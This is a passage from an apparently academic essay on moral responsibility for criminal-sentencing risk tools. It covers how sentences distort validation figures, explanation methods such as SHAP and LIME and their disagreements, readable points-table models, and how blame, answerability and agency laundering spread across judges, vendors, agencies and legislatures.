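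Ordinary validation can't detect the effect. Suppose that of every 100 flagged men, 40 would reoffend after probation and 51 would after prison. If judges send all of them to prison, a follow-up study will find that 51 percent reoffend, the same figure as in the burglary case. A judge will take that figure as the risk she is protecting the public from, although 11 of the 51 reoffend because of sentences like hers. The tool's positive predictive value would have been lower if nobody had acted on its scores.

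The effect can also get into a model before anyone uses it. In one of Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's examples, people with blue hair happen to have gone to prison more often than others, and prison makes people more likely to reoffend. Blue hair then predicts reoffending, and a computer searching for useful inputs will find it. The link disappears among people who got the same kind of sentence. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no tool whose developers have corrected for this. The vendor of COMPAS wrote that an older British score had strongly influenced the tool's development, and the designers of that score acknowledged that it did not account for the effect of the sentence.

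It is hard to say how large the effect is in practice. Tyler is an invented case, and the evidence on prison is mixed, since incarceration seems to have reduced reoffending among people near the cutoff in Virginia. If prison does prevent crimes, the distortion runs in the other direction, because a man who would have burgled a house is in a cell instead and the validation study counts his high score as a false alarm. In either case, the developer has measured what happened to people after the sentences they received, while the judge wants to know what this man would do after each sentence she could give.

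Khosrowi and van Basshuysen conclude that developers have a duty to provide separate predictions for prison and for alternatives such as probation, and that they should answer for harms that result if they don't. Judges should ask for such predictions and think about what they imply. The predictions would be very useful to a judge, who could see whether prison was likely to make the man more dangerous. But producing them is much harder than testing software. Judges send people to prison partly for reasons that no record contains, so those who went and those who didn't were different to begin with. Comparisons at a cutoff, like the one in Virginia, avoid this problem for people near the cutoff but provide little information about anyone else.

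Blaming developers for not having these predictions, then, would be too harsh. But they can fairly be blamed for presenting a figure like 51 percent as a fact about the men when they know, or could easily know, that it partly reflects what the courts did to those men.

### Can anyone foresee what a learning system will do?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. But Matthias thought that if a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, neither of them can predict what it will do, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible. Coeckelbergh presents this as a problem about control, but the maker and operator lack control because they can't predict what the machine will do, so it is equally a problem about knowledge.

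The argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning while people use it. If a risk tool refitted itself every month to the latest arrests, its developers might test it carefully in January and have no idea in June how it would rate the burglar. A change in police tactics could change his rating between his conviction and his sentencing.

Judging by their public descriptions, the tools that courts use do not work this way. A computer fits the weights once, and they then stay fixed. OXREC's weights still come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. If anything, such tools are updated too rarely. Someone who has a finished model can find out what score it will give to any set of answers by entering them, and the Dutch inspectors did this for every possible set. With many more inputs that would be impossible, but the developers could still test as many cases as they liked before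 selling the model to a court. They may be unable to say in advance what a neural network will learn, but they don't have to release it until they have seen how it behaves.

Developers can't foresee which scores will be mistaken. In the group of 1,000 from the earlier example, the tool flagged 175 people who were not going to reoffend. A developer who has tested the tool can expect about 175 such people in every similar thousand, some of whom will spend longer in prison because they were flagged. Matthias's conclusion follows only if responsibility for those extra years requires her to foresee something more specific than that.

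### General and specific foresight

Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight has to be. Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately turns himself into a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays off some employees with great cruelty, without realising that he is doing anything wrong. Vargas objects to tracing Jeff's blame back to his choice as a teenager, because he couldn't have foreseen then that it would lead to these people losing their jobs in this way. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that it is enough that he could have foreseen that he would treat people badly if he became a jerk.

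On Fischer and Tognazzini's view, the developer easily meets the requirement because she foresaw that the tool would wrongly flag people and that judges would give some of them longer sentences, and the burglar is one of them. Zimmerman and Vargas require foresight of the specific harm. If that means foreseeing what happens to this particular burglar, she doesn't meet their requirement.

That reading is too demanding. Someone who drops a brick from a bridge onto a busy road doesn't know whose windscreen it will break, but nobody would accept that as an excuse, because the victim's identity makes no difference to whether he should drop it. Similarly, the developer's reasons for lowering the error rate, or for warning judges about it, don't depend on who the 175 people are. Defenders of specific foresight could agree and say they meant to require only foresight of the particular *kind* of harm,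 but the developer has that too.

But foresight can also be too general to count toward responsibility. Everyone who builds something knows that it may go wrong. If that were enough, the developer of Tyler's tool would have foreseen the shooting, and the inventor of the decision tree might have too. A reasonable test is whether what a person foresaw gave her a reason to act differently in a way that would have reduced the harm. The Dutch programmers knew that software contains mistakes, and this knowledge passes the test because it was a reason to run the checks that would have exposed the swapped formulas. Knowing that prison makes some people worse is a reason for Tyler's developer to study the effects of different sentences. But it hardly allowed her to foresee a gang, a robbery and a killing, and she seems responsible, at most, for exposing people like Tyler to more time in prison than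 their risk justified.

Foreseeing harm doesn't settle whether a developer is to blame, either. A surgeon can be right to operate even though she foresees that some of her patients will die. If judges working without the tool would have wrongly imprisoned 250 people in every thousand, a developer who foresees 175 with it may have helped the people it scores. Her defense is much weaker if she never found out how often judges made this mistake without it.

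A developer can also know something about which people the model may have mislabeled. If she trains ten models and they split evenly on a burglar, she still doesn't know whether he will reoffend, but she knows that his label is less secure than that of a man about whom all ten agree. She could tell the judge this on the form. If she leaves it out, she can't fairly claim that she knew only how the model performs on average.

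## Whether explanations and simpler models supply the missing knowledge

To know why she is adding a year to the burglar's sentence, a judge needs to know which of his entries raised his score the most. His completed form doesn't show this, but explanation methods are supposed to. They report which inputs most affected a score that a model has already produced, so a court could use them without changing its tool. Some researchers would rather replace any model that needs explaining with one that a judge can read.

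### How attribution works

An attribution method divides a score among the inputs. For a regression, the calculation is simple. The software picks someone to compare the man with, subtracts that person's value for each input from his, and multiplies the difference by the model's weight:

contribution of an input = weight × (his value − comparison value)

In the invented model, each prior arrest adds 0.30 to the log-odds of a new arrest and each year of age subtracts 0.04. Suppose the average defendant is 34 and has two prior arrests. Compared with that defendant, the 22-year-old with three prior arrests gets −0.04 × (22 − 34) = +0.48 from his age and 0.30 × (3 − 2) = +0.30 from his extra arrest. The sum, 0.78, is the gap between his log-odds (−0.26) and the average defendant's (−1.04). A judge who saw these figures would conclude that his youth raised his score more than his record did.

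She would conclude something else if the software compared him with other people.

| Compared with | From age | From arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Average defendant (34, two arrests) | +0.48 | +0.30 |
| Average 22-year-old (one arrest) | 0 | +0.60 |
| Average prisoner (34, five arrests) | +0.48 | −0.60 |

If he is compared with an average 22-year-old, his record explains all of the difference in estimated risk and his age explains none of it. If he is compared with an average prisoner, his record lowers his estimated risk. Every row is correct and gives the same estimate, a 43.5 percent chance of a new arrest.

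The right comparison depends on what the judge wants to know. If she wants to be more lenient with a young man because of his age, but worries that the label already counts his youth against him, she needs a comparison with older people. Software that compares him with people his own age hides the effect of his youth. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that the assumptions built into explanation methods affect whether the explanations are valid. The comparison group is one such assumption, and a judge may not know that anyone chose it.

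Explaining a prediction takes a longer procedure when the model has no fixed weight for each input. SHAP, a popular method, uses one from game theory. It starts with the comparison person's record, swaps in the man's entries one at a time, and measures how much the prediction changes at each swap. The order of the swaps can affect these changes, so SHAP averages each entry's change over the possible orders.

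Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance of a new arrest to anyone under 25 with three or more prior arrests, and 20 percent to everyone else. The 22-year-old gets 60 percent and the average defendant gets 20. If the software swaps in his age first, the score stays at 20 percent until it swaps in his arrests, which add 40 points. If it swaps in his arrests first, his age adds the 40 points. Each factor therefore adds an average of 20 points across the two orders.

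If a judge thinks youth shouldn't count against the defendant and subtracts the 20 points for age, the result is a risk of 40 percent, but the model gives an older man with the same arrests only 20 percent. Subtraction would have worked in the regression, where taking 0.48 off the defendant's log-odds gives the score for a 34-year-old with three arrests. The two attributions look alike, and neither shows which kind of model it came from.

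LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of the man's record, runs them through the model, and fits a small linear formula to the results. The copies most similar to his actual record count most. The judge then reads the formula's weights, but the formula may not behave like the model.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to someone's record that would have changed the result. Given a target result and a way to measure the size of a change, the software searches for the nearest record that produces that result. *Freedom under algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a rideshare driver who learns that three more trips during Friday's peak period would have earned him a £75 bonus.

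With the earlier comparison group, "high" started at log-odds of −0.30, so the 22-year-old (−0.26) only just got the label. He would have been labeled "medium" if he had had two arrests instead of three (−0.56) or had been 24 (−0.34). Both explanations are true. Which change is smaller depends on how many years of age the software treats as equal to one arrest.

Either explanation would help the judge, because she would learn that the label was a close call and depended on a single arrest. She would then have a reason to check whether the police arrested the right man all three times. Loomis could have used an explanation like this to check whether a wrong entry mattered.

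But the driver can accept more trips next Friday, whereas the 22-year-old can't undo an arrest and can only wait to turn 24. Rudin (2018) also objects, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that counterfactuals generally don't help a decision-maker combine a score with information the model lacks. If the man has stopped drinking since his last arrest, knowing that two arrests would have made him "medium" doesn't help the judge decide how to allow for that.

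### How often explanations disagree

Explanation methods can disagree even about the invented model, which has only two inputs. Some methods use *gradients*, which measure how fast the output changes as one input changes. The gradients are 0.30 per arrest and −0.04 per year of age, so arrests look more important. Another method multiplies each gradient by the man's own value, which gives +0.90 for his three arrests and −0.88 for his 22 years, so his age seems to have lowered his score. But in the comparison with the average defendant, his age raised his score, and by more than his arrests did.

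*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. They mostly didn't mind if the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales, but they did mind if the methods picked different inputs as the most important, ranked the inputs differently, or disagreed about whether an input raised or lowered the result.

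Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of inputs that appear in both methods' top *k*:

feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-*k* lists / *k*

*Rank agreement* also requires the inputs to be in the same position. If one method lists age, arrests and sex, and another lists arrests, age and the type of charge, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0. Two further measures compare the direction of each input's effect, and one of them also requires the positions to match. The last two compare the order of a whole set of inputs.

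They applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on records of 4,937 defendants from the COMPAS data, with seven inputs. The models learned to predict COMPAS's own risk category, not reoffending, so the explanations described imitations of COMPAS. For a neural network, agreement on which five inputs mattered most was relatively high. That is not very reassuring, because any two lists of five from the same seven inputs must share at least three. Agreement on the order of the inputs and the direction of their effects was lower. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs ranked higher by one method tended to be ranked lower by the other.

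The methods formed two pairs that disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients agreed closely with a method that averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the record. Gradients multiplied by the person's values agreed closely with a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline record to the person's own. The pairs probably disagreed because the first measures how sensitive the score is to each input, while the second measures how much of the score each input accounts for.

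Disagreement between explanations was at least as great for the neural network as for a regression, and greater still for a model that sorts news articles by topic, which had many more inputs. So explanations seem least dependable for the models that most need explaining.

Experts had no good way of choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations about the COMPAS network. In 86 percent of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A judge is unlikely to do better, and if the vendor installs only one method, she won't find out that another would have given a conflicting explanation.

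One response is to train models so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. This would spare the judge some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. For instance, all the methods could compare a man only with others his own age and find that his age made no difference, even if it had raised his score.

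### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

An explanation is most useful to a judge if it helps her notice that a score is wrong, but the evidence on this is not encouraging. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly readable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people relied too heavily on algorithms partly because they trusted the explanations too much. Even people with a background in AI misused explanations. It is unclear how far these results apply to judges, who are used to hearing two sides argue about evidence.

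Whether an explanation exposes a mistake probably depends on the kind of mistake. If an explanation lists twelve arrests as the main reason for a man's high score and he has had only two, his lawyer will notice. But OXREC's software gave drug problems too little weight. An explanation would have listed drug problems among the factors that raised the score, just as it would have with the right weight. Because that explanation would have seemed sensible, a probation officer might well have trusted the faulty score more.

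Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be partly wrong, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, so she concludes that nobody can trust it. This seems too strong. An explanation can leave things out without saying anything false, and the attributions for the invented regression were exact. Her argument works better against methods like LIME, which substitute another formula for the model. Even if such a method is right nine times in ten, a judge doesn't know which explanations to ignore.

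Rudin's main example is a model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the records, a second model that does use race might predict the first model's scores quite well. Its "explanation" of a score might then be that the defendant is Black, although the first model never used that fact. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's error rates, which are based on counts of what happened and don't depend on any explanation of the scores.

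### Explanations that give reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert needs an explanation to be responsible for discriminating against April, and they describe what it should contain. They distinguish *normative* reasons, which are facts that count for or against a decision, from *motivating* reasons, which are whatever the decision-maker relied on, true or not. They want software to report its motivating reasons so that a person can check whether they are good reasons. In their view, the explanation should list the main considerations, how strongly each one counted, and whether any strengthened, weakened or cancelled another.

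It matters when the tool treats one fact as cancelling another, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what follows. Suppose a burglar has a job waiting for him. The judge counts this in his favour, but the tool gives it no weight because he has lost four jobs in two years. If the report includes that reason, she can check whether he really lost four jobs. If he did, she may still give the new job weight because two of the employers went bankrupt.

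An ordinary attribution would show only a zero beside the job. A counterfactual would be ambiguous too. Baum and colleagues imagine that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and that the software would have recommended her if not for the bribe. Herbert can't tell from this counterfactual whether the software counted the bribe against her, stopped counting her degree in her favour, or both, and he might agree with one and not the other.

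Baum and colleagues acknowledge that such reports may be hard to produce. A neural network may not go through anything like a reasoning process, or the process may be hidden in its weights, or people may be unable to understand it. They reply that people's accounts of their own reasons are also simplified. They suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations as the original for similar cases, and taking the reasons from that system. They see LIME as a good starting point. But the judge would then be reading the simpler system's reasons instead of the original's, which is what Rudin objects to.

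Language models can write fluent reasons for anything. Sarkar (2024) argues that when a language model explains its own output, the explanation does not accurately reflect the process that produced it, though it may still prompt the reader to think critically. Baum and colleagues want the information that actually contributed to a recommendation, so a plausible explanation that a language model made up afterwards would not be enough.

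Reasons are much easier to give for the points tables and simple regressions that most courts use today, because no entry cancels out another. The judge mainly needs someone to show her how much each entry added to the score.

The philosopher Scott Robbins doubts that explanations are worth demanding. He argues that they help only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case we could write the rules ourselves and wouldn't need an opaque model. But people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A judge who learns that a tool counted a man's father against him knows at once that she objects, even if she couldn't write down the right weights for everything else.

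### What explanations do for responsibility

If a responsibility gap opens because nobody knew what a system would do, explanations can supply the missing knowledge only in part. An attribution explains one score after the model has produced it, which may help a judge who has yet to pass sentence. It does much less for a developer, who needed to know before selling the model how it would treat thousands of people. If the attribution is unfaithful to the model, the judge has a false belief about what she is doing, which is no better for responsibility than having no belief.

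*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that avoiding responsibility gaps often depends on whether the person using the system can access the system's reasons. It also quotes the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who considers explainability neither sufficient nor necessary. Both positions are reasonable. No explanation would have let Louisiana's parole board release Calvin Alexander, and a judge who gives a man too long a sentence for a 51 percent risk can be responsible for it without having an explanation.

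Explanations also don't establish whether the reasons they give are good. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), methods that identify the influential inputs leave open whether the reasoning behind a prediction is defensible by any explicit standard. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, adds that the moral grounds for wanting explanations often call for explanations that are difficult or impossible to get from an automated system. The burglar wants to know why he deserves five years, and learning that his age added 0.48 to his risk score doesn't explain that.

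Lima and colleagues worry that explanations could make matters worse by misdirecting blame. People blame others partly for the reasons they act on, so a system that seems to give reasons may seem to deserve blame itself. They cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Blame may also fall on the person affected by the decision. If the burglar reads that one fewer arrest would have made him "medium", the explanation suggests that he could have avoided the fifth year. Lima and colleagues think this impression of control is false, and that developers could exploit it to avoid blame.

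Most of Lima and colleagues' evidence about explanations is indirect, and they leave the responsibility of users such as judges to later work. But their worry is compatible with what Baum and colleagues say, because Baum and colleagues are concerned with who *is* responsible and Lima and colleagues with who *seems* responsible. An explanation could make a judge more blameworthy, because she now knows what the tool counted, while the public blames her less, because the reasons appear to be the tool's.

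Explanations may also help some people much more than others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether everyone who receives it can use it to understand and contest the decision. A written list of factors fails this test for Alexander, who cannot read, even if every other prisoner gets the same list.

### Models simple enough to read

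Rudin's alternative is to stop explaining black boxes and use models that need no separate explanation. One of her examples was fitted by a computer to the Broward County records, and it fits in four lines:

- if a man is 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest;
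- otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data. A judge can also see in a few seconds that it predicts arrest for Stevenson and Slobogin's James, who faces a marijuana charge, because he is 18 and male. She can also see how crude the rule is, since the prediction for a man with three prior offences changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 24th birthday.

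Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, tested the idea more thoroughly. (This is a different Wang from the one who reviewed parole boards, and Rudin is a co-author.) They used records of 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of new offence over six months and over two years, using both readable models and black boxes such as random forests. The best black box never beat the best readable model by more than 0.026 in AUC, and most gaps were below 0.01.

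This is good evidence that complexity adds little to predictions of reoffending, and it fits Dressel and Farid's finding that two inputs did about as well as COMPAS. But the most readable models were not usually the most accurate. The best ones in Broward were sets of charts, one for each input, and one of the Kentucky models had 28 terms based on 14 inputs. Points tables did somewhat worse in Kentucky, where one did slightly worse than an existing public tool for general reoffending. A judge could follow a three-row table during a hearing, but probably not 14 charts.

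Rudin suggests that readable models do so well because, when many different models fit the same records about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. The model multiplicity that makes some people's labels arbitrary may therefore also let a court use a readable tool without losing accuracy.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require vendors to report how well readable models perform. For COMPAS, publishing the formula might be enough, since she thinks its documentation suggests that the model would be readable if it weren't secret. The obstacle is commercial, because it is hard to charge for a very short, simple rule.

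### What a readable model gives a judge

A readable model lets the judge see what it leaves out. Rudin says that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumed that it did might give too much weight to a low score for a man convicted of a brutal assault. If the score came from a points table, she could see that the table had no row for the seriousness of the crime.

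It also lets her redo the sum. If the burglar shows that one of his arrests was a mistake, she can cross it out and see whether his label changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that she could also add her own row, such as one that subtracts three points for drug treatment to offset four points for old drug arrests. No data support the three points, so she would be guessing, though she would be doing so openly.

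Shorter forms are also less likely to contain mistakes. Rudin calculates that if clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms contain an error, because the tool has over 130 items. This figure overstates the problem for the risk scores, which use far fewer items. At the same error rate, about 22 percent of forms with the 25 items behind the general recidivism score would contain an error, compared with about 3 percent of forms with three items.

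### What a readable model leaves unknown

A judge could memorise every row of a points table and still not know what the score predicts. Wang and colleagues print two tables for general reoffending within two years:

| | One point each for |
|---|---|
| Broward | being 31 or younger; four or more prior misdemeanor charges; any charge in the last three years |
| Kentucky | two or more prior arrests; three or more; five or more |

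Both tables convert points into a probability with the same formula, 1/(1 + e^(2 − *points*)), so two points mean a 50 percent chance in either place. In Broward this is the chance of any new charge, but in Kentucky it is the chance of a new charge that leads to a conviction. A judge who moved from one court to the other might read "50 percent" the same way in both. She can't work out the difference from the points, so someone would have to tell her.

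The Kentucky table leaves out age. A 22-year-old and a 45-year-old who each have three prior arrests both get two points there, whereas in Broward the younger man gets a point for his age. Youth may still be linked to higher risk in Kentucky. The computer kept only a few rows, and a judge can't tell from the table whether a missing factor is irrelevant or added too little to be included.

The tables also predict less accurately outside the place where they were built. When Wang and colleagues trained readable models in Broward and tested them in Kentucky, the AUC for general reoffending over two years fell by between 0.046 and 0.12. For black boxes, it fell by between 0.051 and 0.086. These drops are much larger than the gaps between readable models and black boxes, so a tool's accuracy depends more on where its records come from than on whether anyone can read it. Being able to follow every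 step may make a judge more inclined to trust a tool that nobody has tested in her county.

She also can't see how good the records were. A row for prior arrests looks the same whether or not the police arrested the right people, and the table doesn't show how much of the reoffending resulted from earlier sentences.

Judges may miss information even when it is on the page. Virginia's worksheet is as readable as Rudin could want, but judges there get almost no training in it. Still, a readable tool weakens some of their excuses for not knowing. If a Virginia judge adds a year for a high score without realising that most of the points came from the defendant's age, she could have learned this in a minute from the sheet in front of her. She has a much better excuse for not knowing that the clerk entered the wrong date of birth.

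## Who is responsible when no one person knows enough

A burglar can spend an extra year in prison because his father was imprisoned, without anyone having decided that he should. Suppose a company builds a risk tool for assigning prisoners to treatment. The tool counts a father's time in prison because this predicts reoffending. A state corrections department buys the tool and later starts printing its scores in presentence reports, because the legislature has told judges to consider validated evidence of risk. A judge sees the burglar rated "high risk" and gives him five years instead of four.

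The company knows what the tool counts, but not that judges are lengthening sentences because of its scores. The department knows that judges see the scores, but not what goes into them. The judge knows how long the sentence is and that the label affected it, but knows nothing about the father. The legislators had never heard of the tool when they passed the law. None of these people is aware that the state is punishing a man for what his father did, although together they have all the facts.

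Knowledge and control often divide along these lines in practice.

| | Knows or can find out | Controls | May not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The man's circumstances and the length of the sentence | The sentence, if the score is advisory | What the tool counts and how often it is wrong locally |
| Agency that bought the tool | Where the scores go and who later reoffends | Which tool to use, whether to test it and how to train staff | The formula, if it is secret, and how much weight judges give the scores |
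| Vendor | The inputs, the weights and the records behind them | The design and what to disclose | How courts use the scores and what happens to the people scored |
| Legislature | What the law is for | Whether scores bind anyone, and whether agencies must test tools and vendors must disclose them | Nearly everything about how a particular tool works |

The court that wrote the Loomis warnings apparently knew neither Northpointe's formula nor the corrections department's new comparison group.

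### The problem of many hands

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for something that many people brought about together. Sometimes the difficulty is only that outsiders can't tell who did what, and a good investigation would solve it. But investigators might find out exactly what everyone did in the burglar's sentencing and still find nobody who knew enough to be blameworthy. Even if the group together knew all the relevant facts, each person might have known too few of them to understand what she was doing.

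*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) mentions a "problem of many things", in which a system's interacting parts also make it harder to find the responsible person. In the Dutch probation service's tool, for example, the published formula was sound but the software was faulty.

People in such systems can also plead ignorance, hide behind their employer, or say they had too little power to change anything. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, draws these excuses from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought they were sometimes true. Young proposed that, besides any individual blame, everyone whose actions help keep an unjust process going shares responsibility for it. For a judge, this might mean joining her colleagues in asking the department what the scores count.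 This is a sensible demand, but each judge can easily wait for the others to ask.

Baum and colleagues doubt that tracing the blame back to whoever built or bought the tool would help April, the applicant whom Herbert rejected because of biased software. Derivative blame requires an earlier fault, and there may not have been one. The developers may have tested the software as well as anyone could, and the buyers may have relied on its accreditation. This is one reason Baum and colleagues want Herbert himself to have an explanation.

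They are probably too pessimistic about courts. The department in the burglar's case took a tool meant for treatment and gave its scores to sentencing judges without asking whether it was suitable for sentencing. That was a fault, and the department could have foreseen the kind of harm that followed. But if it had asked, and experts had wrongly assured it that the tool was suitable, it would be much harder to say who was to blame.

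### Accepting a gap

If nobody meets the conditions for blame, we could accept that nobody is to blame. Matthias thought learning machines would create such responsibility gaps, and Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, agree with him about medicine. They imagine a radiologist who thinks a tumour is malignant. Software with a better record than his classifies it as benign, and he has wrongly disagreed with the software before. He defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

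Lang and colleagues consider two ways to deny that this leaves a gap. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong, because the radiologist followed the accepted standard of care and even good tests make some mistakes. Or perhaps the radiologist is responsible because he chose to defer. Ezio Di Nucci takes the second view about delegation in general. He thinks that if a hospital lets software run a lottery for scarce treatment, its staff are as responsible for the results as if they had thrown darts at a board.

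Di Nucci is right that people remain responsible for choices they delegate. A judge who decides to rely on a score is responsible for relying on it. But someone who throws a dart to choose a patient knows how the choice is made, whereas the judge doesn't know that the tool rates men as riskier if their fathers went to prison. Her decision to delegate makes her responsible for the burglar's fifth year in prison, but not obviously for punishing him for his father's imprisonment.

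Lang and colleagues propose that doctors, hospitals, programmers and their companies each voluntarily take on part of the responsibility for harms that aren't strictly their fault. They leave open whether this would work outside medicine. A judge who followed their advice would take responsibility for putting right a mistaken fifth year, for example by explaining what happened and supporting an application to shorten the sentence.

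According to Kiener in *AI and Responsibility*, the strongest objection to such proposals is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing by declaring that she has it. Sentencing also poses a practical problem, because a judge would seldom know that there was anything to take responsibility for. The radiologist finds out about his mistake when the patient gets worse, but a judge rarely finds out that a fifth year was unnecessary, because a man in prison can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble at home.

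Philosophers also disagree about whether a responsibility gap would be a reason not to use the technology. Lang and colleagues follow Christian List, who would tolerate a new form of AI only if people can fill any gaps it creates. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, writing about military AI, would tolerate the gaps if the benefits were large enough. Risk scores in sentencing would have some trouble meeting that condition. Virginia's older tool made little difference overall to incarceration or reoffending, so there would be little benefit to weigh against an unexplained year in prison.

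### Too much responsibility

Kiener thinks that harms from AI leave too many people responsible, not too few. On his view, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. She need not have been at fault or foreseen anything. He calls this *strict moral answerability*.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is taking every care runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, in which he acknowledges his part in the death, explains what precautions he took and assures them that he meant no harm. He doesn't need to say much, but shrugging the death off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would disrespect the parents.

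Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and don't go, I now have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver likewise had an obligation to protect pedestrians. He did all he could, but the child is dead, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive, but he thinks strict answerability best explains what the driver owes. David Shoemaker holds that the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment of his that he could defend or revise.

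The view suits harms with many causes. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car crashes one foggy day, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that both people must answer for the whole crash. Each person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people are involved. A larger contribution can strengthen someone's obligation to answer, or make her the right person to ask first, but people who contributed only a little must still answer.

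So the judge, the department, the vendor and arguably the legislators must all answer to the burglar, because each had some obligation to guard against needless imprisonment and each contributed to it. The vendor can't refuse to answer by saying it never foresaw this use of its tool.

But the causation requirement is hard to apply to risk scores. Kiener excludes people whose contribution was only a backup that never took effect. Northpointe therefore owes Loomis an answer if COMPAS changed his sentence, but not if Judge Horne was right that it made no difference. Even judges often can't tell whether a score changed a particular sentence, so a defendant may have no way of knowing whether a vendor owes him an answer.

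Kiener himself worries more about how many people may be responsible. If dozens must answer, questioning them all is impractical, and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that volunteers could help. Someone who takes responsibility was already answerable, but by volunteering she permits others to hold her responsible, so they don't treat her unjustly by asking her first.

The dilemma seems less serious for sentencing than for cars. Starting with the judge isn't arbitrary, because she imposed the sentence in open court and giving reasons is part of her job. She can explain why the label made a year's difference to the sentence. The department can explain why it put the scores in the report, and the vendor can explain what raised the burglar's score. Unlike blame, answerability doesn't require one person to have all the knowledge, so the burglar could get a complete answer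 in parts. A vendor's trade secret would prevent this, even if everyone else was willing to explain their part.

Some critics deny that strict answerability is real moral responsibility, or reply that a gap in blame remains. Kiener answers that a gap requires both a lack of responsibility and a need for it. Once everyone gives a proper answer, he sees no need for blame unless the answers reveal a fault. That may satisfy the parents of the child in Williams's example, since the driver didn't mean to hit anyone and can reasonably say "I did my best." But the judge meant to give the burglar five years, and the burglar is asking for a reason that justifies the fifth. Buddeberg similarly argues that human overseers can't justify a result if nobody understands how the system reached it. They can at best explain why people were using the system.

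### Agency laundering

People sometimes arrange things so that they seem not to be responsible when they are. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this with money laundering, in which criminals hide illegal income by mixing it with legal income. They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but she doesn't want to face its supporters, so she appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it. When the supporters complain, she says it was the committee's decision.

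On their definition, a person launders her agency if:

1. she is morally responsible for some area of decisions;
2. she ensures that another person, process or thing helps to cause what happens in that area;
3. she suggests, openly or not, that its contribution has qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. this obscures how much she herself caused;
5. as a result, she fails to give a proper account of things for which she is responsible.

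The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had appointed the same committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would have to account only for appointing it.

Rubel and colleagues find a real case in Houston, where the school district fired teachers partly because of scores from a program called EVAAS. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress. But progress depends on much besides the teacher, so this defense didn't show that the teachers were bad at their jobs, which was the reason they were given for being fired.

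They reach the opposite conclusion about Loomis. The trial judge was responsible for the sentence, COMPAS plausibly had some effect on it, and by using the score the judge implied that it was reliable and fair. But he also gave his own reasons, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court required judges to support a sentence with factors independent of the score. Judges who follow these rules can't use COMPAS to avoid responsibility for their sentences.

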